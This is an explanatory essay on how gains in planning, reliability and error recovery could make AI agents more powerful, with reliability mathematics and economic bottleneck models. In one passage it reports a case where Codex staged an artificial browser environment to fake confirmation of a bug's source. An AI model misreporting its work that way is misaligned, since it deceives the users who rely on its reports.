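# How a few technical advances could make AI agents far more powerful and change how the world operates

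## What AI agents are and why some people expect a jump

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, acting, receiving the result, and acting again until a task is done. Most of today's agents are built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text one small piece (a "token") at a time. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, while an agent uses it to carry out tasks such as repairing a program. The line between the two is blurry, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. It assigns little agency to an image classifier, which produces an output but does nothing in the world, and a lot to a system that acts open-endedly over a long period to reach a goal.

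Programmers began to rely on agents for daily work around the end of 2025. Some researchers argue that modest gains in how well agents plan, use tools and avoid mistakes could suddenly make them much more capable and soon lead to large changes in research and the economy. Others expect steady growth, new obstacles and slow adoption.

### How a model becomes an agent

Suppose a programmer types "fix the bug in the auth module", where the auth module is the part of an application that handles logins. A model alone can only write text in reply. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the current folder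 and permissions, and the programmer's request. One tool runs commands on the computer, and another records and updates a plan.

The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user.

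For the login bug, the model might begin with a short plan to find the relevant code, see what fails, change it and test the change. It requests several files, and the scaffold pastes in their contents. It then requests a run of the existing tests, and the output shows which ones fail. It edits the code and runs the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* sketches a run for this request in which the agent also has to fix a linting error (a fault reported by an automatic style checker) and run the tests once more before it saves the final version. The model can make these corrections because each failure comes back as text that it can use at the next step.

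A weakness of this design is that the prompt grows with every call, because each call includes the whole history, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. Carrying the history forward also means that a wrong guess at the third step can still be in the record at the thirtieth, affecting everything after it, unless the agent discovers the mistake from a later result.

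Here, planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out correctly. An agent that diagnoses the login bug correctly but then edits the wrong file has planned well and executed badly. Tool use means choosing a suitable tool, calling it properly and reading the result correctly.

Reliability, which is easy to confuse with ability, is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or a similar task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show inconsistency. On the tasks it always failed, the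 agent lacked something it needed, and trying again would not help.

Users also need to know whether an agent's report of success is true. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find the code change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change, reported that a test confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried the same thing by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver.

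The last basic term is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, one of which was a nine-minute repair to the input files of a molecular simulation, and had agents attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. An 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

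A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them, so the number does not cover all two-hour work. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, and a maintainer who knows the code may need far less time.

### The overhang argument

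Models know a great deal and do short tasks well, but they are worse at carrying out long plans. If they already have the knowledge they need and lack the ability to see a plan through, gaining that ability could make them much more capable all at once. Writers on AI use the term "overhang" for ability that a model has but can't yet use.

Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence that the trouble lies in following through. They classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and attributed only four to poor planning or a poor choice of tool. In 20, the agent either kept repeating an action that had already failed or gave up too early. Among 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, repetition fell from 12 cases to two, but giving up early rose from eight to 16. The samples are small, and o1 was failing on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Still, the pattern complicates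 a simple version of the argument, because one fault in execution nearly disappeared while another became more common.

Jeffrey Ladish (2023) named the idea in *The Agency Overhang*, written shortly after GPT-4's release. Ladish defined agency as the ability to generate and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a program of cancer research. The more steps a system's plans could have, the more agentic it was. Ladish thought GPT-4 was already superhuman in several respects but had little agency. This gap might close suddenly during training, or over weeks or months, and Ladish considered either dangerous, partly because people might underestimate how fast a familiar system could change.

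Ladish's main point was that the risk does not depend on how the gap closes, which might happen through more training on the same sort of data, new training methods, or better scaffolds. Testing a model without a scaffold therefore cannot establish that it is safe, because someone may later plug it into a better one. A model that writes good code might also improve its own scaffold, which would take far less computing power than training a new model. Ladish did not expect such self-improvement to achieve much in 2023, since agents were far worse at programming than people.

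In *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, Larks (2024) made a related argument, in which one AI system can supply an ability that another lacks. Earlier writers had imagined goal-seeking AI starting out weak and improving gradually, which would have left a period when it did little harm. But language models arrived first. Larks argued that they can plan and forecast but do not pursue goals of their own. A goal-seeking system built later would not have to start out weak, because it could get its plans from a language model.

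The two posts lead to nearly opposite advice. Ladish wanted developers to stop training more powerful models and to study agency slowly in weaker ones. Larks raised the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planners, so that goal-seeking systems would arrive before the overhang got too large. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, also thought it was good that people were experimenting with agents early. One reader disagreed with Larks, arguing that we were lucky to get models without goals and that society can decline to build the dangerous kind, as it has with human cloning.

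Neither post estimates how much ability is waiting to be released. For the gap to produce a jump, the missing part must be small compared with what it unlocks, and it must arrive more or less whole. If "carrying out a plan" is a dozen separate skills, each may release a little ability as it improves, and the overhang would shrink gradually. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later built a fuller forecast on a similar idea.

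### The first agents

Programmers gave the argument an early test in the spring of 2023, when they released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scaffolds that had GPT-4 write a list of tasks for a goal and then work through it. Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. Ladish wrote that it was unclear how far scaffolds could take GPT-4, but thought that these models had a lot of latent planning ability that scaffolds could draw out. A reader who had tested AutoGPT expected that a longer context window and small refinements would be enough.

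Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that GPT-4 usually produced a reasonable list of tasks and sometimes finished a few of them. Then it would make a small mistake, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of moving on to the second. Most users had given up on both programs by the end of the year.

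The scaffolds lacked a model that could recover from its own errors. A model that learns only by imitating good examples rarely sees what to do after a mistake, so one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another. The computer scientist Stéphane Ross ran into this problem around 2009 with a program that learned a kart-racing game by copying his play. It drove well for a few seconds, drifted, and fell off the track. It improved once Ross let it drive and showed it how to steer back. In 2024, companies applied a comparable remedy to language models on a large scale by putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Working agents began to appear in the second half of that year.

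A clever scaffold was not enough at the time, despite hopes that it would be, but Ladish guessed correctly that further training would make agents considerably better. The gap took years to narrow, and the underlying models were improving throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the later progress came from abilities the earlier models already had and how much came from new ones.

### Three things "sudden" can mean

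People who argue about a jump often fail to distinguish between three kinds. The first is a jump in measured ability, where scores rise well above their earlier trend. The second is a jump in usefulness, where people suddenly find an agent worth using for work they used to do themselves. The third is a jump in the effects on the world, such as changes in output, prices, jobs or the pace of research.

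The login bug shows how an agent's usefulness can jump without a jump in its measured ability, and vice versa. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix such a bug by hand and half an hour to brief an agent and check its work, and must still spend the full hour whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 45% of the time, the average bug takes 63 minutes, so using the agent wastes time. At 55%, the average is 57 minutes, so it saves time. An ordinary ten-point improvement has made the agent worth using. If a single new model had instead raised the success rate from 5% to 45%, measured ability would have jumped far more, but a sensible programmer would still fix the bug by hand.

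Adopting an AI agent may not have immediate effects. If every programmer at a company uses a coding agent but finished repairs wait for a monthly security review, customers may get them no sooner than before. Conversely, if several large banks lifted a ban on coding agents in the same month, the number of repaired programs would jump even if the agents had not improved in a year.

Something like the first case seems to have happened in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls both models incremental improvements that nevertheless crossed "an invisible line": coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for everyday use. *November Inflection* (2026), written by a programmer of almost four decades who stopped writing code by hand around then, dates the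 change to the same month. Both accounts come from individual programmers, and the second quotes Willison, so they are not quite independent. They are good evidence that agents suddenly became more useful to programmers like these, but they provide little evidence about the economy.

### Agents in late 2026 and the two expectations

Agents have since moved well beyond fixing bugs. Willison writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that the strongest models can now solve most problems by brute force if the user defines a goal and provides the right tools. One agent spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing a strategy game that Willison had found dull, and made it fun to play. Other agents used five microphones in a room full of boxes to locate the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimeters.

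AI models do less well on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. In METR's latest round of tests, for example, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

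People who expect a jump now point less to a single missing skill than to AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

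By contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites records from inside OpenAI and Google showing that agents there reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and have improved more slowly than the best-known forecasts predicted. On this view, agents will keep improving, but messy work, human checking and slow adoption will limit their effects. Much of the disagreement is about whether agents that succeed at tasks a computer can grade will also succeed at work it cannot grade.

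## The mathematics of reliability over long tasks

The claim that modest gains could make agents far more powerful rests on simple mathematics. A long task is a chain of steps, and a small change in how often each step fails can greatly change how many steps the agent can complete.

### From steps to tasks

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps do not affect one another, and that the agent never repairs an error, so a single wrong step ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with some chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

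n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance (s = 50%) of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, 6,931. When errors are rare, n is very close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long. If fixing the login bug takes 300 steps, the agent will succeed about 5% of the time at 99% accuracy, 74% at 99.9% and 97% at 99.99%.

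*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests. If an agent's score on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, a tester may conclude that progress has almost stopped, although the agent can now complete tasks a hundred times as long. Gains in step accuracy also shrink when task length doubles at regular intervals. As task length doubles from one step up to 64, the accuracy the agent needs rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, so the gain per doubling falls from 21 percentage points to one.

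The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue the opposite. In a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, until a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. The arithmetic supports both points, since an agent with any fixed accuracy below 100% will fail if the task is long enough, but the length at which this happens depends heavily on the accuracy.

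Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it means eliminating nine in every ten errors, and the formula doesn't account for how hard that is or how long it takes. If researchers halve the error rate every year, task length doubles every year, which is fast but steady growth. For task length to jump above its earlier trend, the error rate must start falling faster than before.

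Success on tasks of a given length can change more abruptly. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time must make about 22 times fewer errors to succeed 90% of the time. If errors halve every seven months, which would match the trend that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025, this takes about two and a half years. At some point during that time, the agent becomes worth using, as with the login bug. But agents will become worth using at different times for tasks of different lengths, so the effect on a whole company or economy will be more gradual than the effect on any one job.

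### Repairing errors

Real agents do repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any harm, only the rest can ruin the task, and the effective error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors has an effective error rate of one in a thousand, so it reaches 693 steps instead of 69. If it repairs 99% of its errors, it reaches 6,931. Raising the repair rate, r, from 90% to 99% therefore increases task length as much as cutting the agent's original error rate tenfold.

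The two kinds of improvement also multiply. An agent that halves its errors and goes from repairing 80% of them to repairing 90% can do tasks four times as long. This is the best mathematical support for the idea that a few modest advances could combine into a large one. A new training method that made agents good at recovering from mistakes would produce a jump in task length, even if their step accuracy did not change.

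Errors that leave no trace, however, limit how much recovery can help. If 5% of an agent's mistakes cause no failed test, error message or odd result, the agent can repair at most 95% of its mistakes, and recovery can increase the length of the tasks it completes by at most a factor of 20. Repairs also add steps, which can go wrong. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier sums, some made new arithmetic errors while checking.

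### Retries and checks

An agent can also start over. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 22 attempts all fail is 0.9²², or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. If a perfect test that uses negligible resources can pick out a successful attempt, allowing 22 attempts raises the agent's success rate from 10% to about 90%.

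Without a test, the user has 22 results, of which about two are right, and no way to tell which. Picking one at random gives a 10% success rate, as before. Voting can help when right answers tend to agree and wrong ones do not. MAKER, a method in which copies of a model vote on each small step, relies on this principle. But if three wrong answers happen to match, the vote will favor them over two right ones.

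Most checks catch some wrong results but not all of them. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. If the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, 69% of the results that pass are correct. If the task gets harder and the agent succeeds on only 1% of attempts, that share falls to 17%. The agent now produces so many wrong results that the 5% the check accepts outnumber the correct ones, so longer tasks need better checks as well as better agents.

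Checks help most when they can run partway through a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 690-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so if the only check comes at the end, each success takes about 700,000 steps on average. If a test can run after every 69 steps and the agent can return to the last point that passed, each stretch takes two attempts on average and the whole task takes about 1,400 steps, or one five-hundredth as many.

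Agents should improve first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming with good tests or writing formal proofs. Easy checks make retries useful and limit how far an error can spread. They also help in training, because reinforcement learning needs some way of telling which attempts succeeded. A business plan or a research agenda is much harder to check, because its results may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the quality of the plan.

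The retry arithmetic is too generous because attempts at the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data, in which each model tries the same task several times, and found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the chance of success depended only on task length, this would happen only about 60% of the time. As with GPT-5, some tasks are beyond a given model. Suppose a model averages 10% because it succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Then 22 attempts at each task would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, raising the overall success rate to about 50% rather than the 90% expected from independent attempts.

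### From steps to hours

Nobody can easily count the steps in real work. One command may rename a file and another may rebuild an entire program. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted human working time instead. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work is always the same, however far it has got. The chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

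S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This model has only one number to fit, and Ord found that it matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Ord's model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon would be only about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents will be able to do tasks of a given length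 with 99% reliability about four years after they can do them half the time.

People did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

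Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. It is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does in an aging machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent becomes less likely to fail in each further minute it survives. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour. With k at 0.37, it is 23%. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall but no lower k, although Hamilton warned against drawing strong conclusions from so little data.

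Ord accepted the correction on February 4, 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and is persuaded mainly by the fact that every model came out below 1. The change matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, the two versions give these task lengths:

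| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 25% | 80 hours | 127 hours |
| 10% | 133 hours | 296 hours |

With a falling hazard, the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing a week-long task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of two minutes or less. With a k of 0.37, the human figure, that limit would fall to about 1.5 seconds. This may not be far wrong, though it sounds absurd. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks.

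According to Ord, METR's log-logistic curve puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than Hamilton's Weibull curve does, which would make it 40 minutes instead of two. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of the models better. METR tested several curves by fitting them to part of the data and predicting the rest, and these two did about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but thinks the larger lesson is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

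More testing of the usual kind will not soon settle which curve is right. The curves agree in the middle, where most of the evidence is, but differ where failures are rare. Hamilton estimated that telling them apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

Failures on easy tasks also distort the middle of METR's curve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could now drop more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

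### Where the assumptions fail

Both the step formula and the survival curves treat a long task as a short task with more of the same added on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this directly. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to apply a list of simple arithmetic rules, each to the result of the one before. The tasks had either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 were identical. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap on tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

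Most of the difference on the first model came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of the short task. These are small models doing artificial sums, so the numbers may not apply to agents doing real work. But the result shows that step accuracy can depend on the length of the task. When it does, measuring accuracy on short tasks and raising it to the power n overestimates the chance of finishing a long task correctly. This is another reason to split long tasks at points where somebody can check the work.

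Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer without first reasoning make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but the reasoning models they tested did not.

Unequal difficulty raises a deeper problem for Hamilton's result. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each task, but its half-life is one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones. If half the tasks at every length are hard, it succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate drops by 27% in the first hour, but by only about 6% an hour between four and eight hours. The hazard rate seems to fall over time because almost all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

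Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the original essay, and Zhao proves that it undermines the later conclusion. A fitted k below 1 shows only that the true k within a task is at least that high, so a constant or even rising hazard could produce the same curve. Finding k below 1 for every model does not strengthen that conclusion, because every model faced the same mixture of easy and hard tasks.

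Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Using METR's data on repeated attempts, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, and found signs that it rises for several of the best models. But this analysis assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and that assumption failed in the experiment with the arithmetic rules. So nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work. Hamilton's curve can still describe how often an agent succeeds on a mixed set of tasks, but it is weak support for Hamilton's suggestion that agents differ from people in how their reliability changes during a task, and that developers should train them to close this gap.

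The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how much can go wrong in it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise in the horizon might mean only that an agent has reached a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

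Individual human timings are noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of them are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The kind of work matters even more. In a separate note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Moss (2026) found in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that two tasks of equal length may differ so much in difficulty that the 80% horizon shifts about tenfold depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task or averaged over all tasks.

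### The cost of a completed task

A user who pays for every attempt cares about the cost of a success. If an attempt costs c for each hour of human work that the task contains, and the agent retries until it succeeds, the average cost of one success is

c × t / S(t)

A person's cost rises in proportion to t, but the agent's rises faster, because longer tasks also need more attempts. If an agent costs a tenth as much as a person per hour of work, it is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than 10% of the time. An agent with a 40-hour horizon is therefore cheaper on tasks of up to 133 hours if the hazard is constant, and up to 296 hours if k is 0.6. Making the agent ten times cheaper again would raise the 133-hour limit to 266 hours, but so would halving its hazard rate. If the agent can never complete a task, retrying only adds to the cost.

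Agents may also become more expensive per hour of work as tasks get longer, because they use more computing power. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord studied a METR chart of models released up to mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 per human-hour of work at its most economical task length, but $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. For xAI's Grok 4, the cost rose from 40 cents to $13. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with horizons, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be overstated. If the pattern holds, agents will be able to do a task some time before it makes financial sense to use them for it. The delay may be short, though, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, as the research group Epoch AI points out in reply to Ord.

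Cheaper computing helps less with tasks that people must check. If reviewing an attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the job, an agent that succeeds on fewer than 20% of attempts takes more human time to review than doing the job by hand, even if the agent is free to run. With a 40-hour horizon and a constant hazard, success falls to 20% on tasks of about 93 hours, or 163 hours if k is 0.6. Agents can save human time on longer tasks only if they become more reliable or review takes less human time.

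## The theory of missing skills and bottlenecks

An agent that can't do a whole job can still do part of it and leave the rest to people. How much this helps depends mainly on how much is left. If AI does a share f of a job instantly and people do the remainder at their old pace, the job takes 1 − f of its former time, so it speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI takes over 50 hours of a 100-hour job, a worker's output doubles. At 90 hours, output is 10 times its original level, and at 99 hours it is 100 times. Going from 90 to 99 hours multiplies output by ten because it removes nine of the ten hours of work the person still had to do. Computer engineers know a version of this rule as Amdahl's law.

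*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one worker spent about 319 seconds per motor dipping circuit boards, soldering cables and inspecting finished motors. A robot then took over the soldering, which had taken 163 of those seconds, or 51%. That stage of production could now handle 81% to 99% more motors, just short of the doubling that the rule predicts. But making a motor takes 3,197 seconds in all, and soldering was 5% of that, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

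The share f must be a share of working time, not of cases. If AI handles 90% of an office's insurance claims, but the other 10% are difficult and take 40% of the staff's hours, the office becomes 2.5 times as fast, not ten times. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews inside organizations, also notes that a high success rate on routine cases is not enough to tell whether the remaining cases take more work than average.

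People also have to check what AI produces. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, AI that does 99% of a job speeds it up about nine times instead of 100. Even if AI did the whole job, the speedup would be only ten times.

### The O-ring model

One bad part can also spoil a product, however quickly everyone works. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this fact. It takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The quality of the product, Q, is the product of the qualities of its n parts:

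Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Multiplying the qualities of ten parts gives 0.35 if each is 0.9, and 0.90 if each is 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's chain of steps, but in Kremer's model different people and machines may do the steps. Kremer used the model to explain why workers who make few mistakes tend to work together, and why output and wages rise steeply with skill.

In this model, the value of improving one part depends on the quality of the others. If the other nine parts are at 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.03 to the quality of the product. If the other nine are at 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.08. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's general point that making one link more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

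A missing skill is an extreme case. Suppose an agent does nine parts of a job at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.1. The quality of the whole job is the product, 0.09, which is nearly useless. Raising the tenth part to 0.99 brings it to 0.90. If the other nine parts had been at 0.5, the same improvement would also have multiplied quality by ten, but only from 0.0002 to 0.002, which is too small to notice. This is the overhang argument in mathematical form, since progress on the nine parts stays hidden until the tenth catches up.

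### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that AI models were in roughly this position. Aschenbrenner called removing the defects that held them back "unhobbling". One example was letting a model work through a math problem step by step instead of answering at once. The essay also cited METR's tests of agents that all used the same underlying GPT-4 model. The model succeeded on 5% of tasks in its raw form, 20% with the training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training, better tools and a better scaffold.

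Aschenbrenner listed five remaining limits. Models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer beyond a few simple tools, mostly did not think before answering, could manage only short exchanges, and knew nothing about the user's company. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and is not much use yet, but may be very useful after a month of reading documents and talking to colleagues.

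Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. He estimated that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equal to a few minutes of human thought, whereas a project lasting several months would need millions. A little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan, notice errors and keep going. To estimate the gain, Aschenbrenner used an experiment with the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computing during play made up for ten times less in training. If something similar held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking might improve them as much as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That assumption is very uncertain, because it is easy to check who has won a game of Hex, and much office work has no such test.

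Without these limits, a chatbot would become a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, read its files, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner thought this might require a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

The economic argument depends on how hard each system is to install. A company using a half-finished system has to rebuild its software and procedures around it. If that takes three years and an AI remote worker that fits into existing procedures arrives after two, the company will gain little from AI in the first two years but may gain a great deal soon after. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom" and expected the jump in economic value to be "somewhat discontinuous". He also acknowledged that unhobbling might go less far and produce only expert chatbots, and that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

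Developers have since lifted some of the limits. Reasoning models think before they answer, and agents can work on a technical task for hours. One spent 12 hours rebalancing Willison's strategy game. Computer use has improved unevenly. Agents run commands and edit files well, but METR found much shorter time horizons when they had to operate a computer by sight. Agents also have only partial memory and knowledge of the company. They can read documents and saved notes, but only as much at once as fits in their context window.

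Programmers, however, did adopt intermediate systems, and began to rely on coding agents while several of Aschenbrenner's limits were still in place. Programming may be unusually well suited to agents, because the work already consists of text and commands, and tests can catch many errors. A hospital or an insurance company would have to rebuild more of its processes to use them, so waiting for a better system might make more sense there.

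### When the bottleneck moves

Economists and AI optimists often use the same mathematics but reach opposite conclusions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. If AI writes code instantly, the finished code waits for a person to review it. If AI reviews it too, the code may wait for a manager's permission, a customer's decision or a technician to install a machine. Each improvement helps, but the next bottleneck limits the gain.

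Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when some tasks are automated, workers spend more time on the rest, an effect the paper calls the focus mechanism. Suppose a manager spends half the day scheduling and half negotiating, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. If software takes over the scheduling but does it only 60% as well as the manager did, the manager can negotiate all day, which doubles the quality of negotiation. Total output then rises by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), even though the scheduling is worse. Looking at each task separately would miss this gain.

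The same mechanism can make the last task harder to automate. With three equal tasks instead of two, automating the first raises output if the machine is at least 44% as good as the worker originally was. The threshold rises to 75% for the second task, because the worker now has more time for it, and to 300% for the third, because the worker now spends the whole day on it. These figures ignore savings on wages and assume that a worker who spends three times as long on a task does it three times as well, which is unrealistic for work like negotiating. But they illustrate why the remaining human work can become more valuable as automation advances, and Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise as a result.

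Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this theory to a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents might spend the time on strategy and serve clients better, or the firm might need fewer lawyers. Gans argues that the outcome depends on which tasks remain, whether extra attention improves them, and how much demand grows as prices fall.

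### Weak links in a whole economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back production "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

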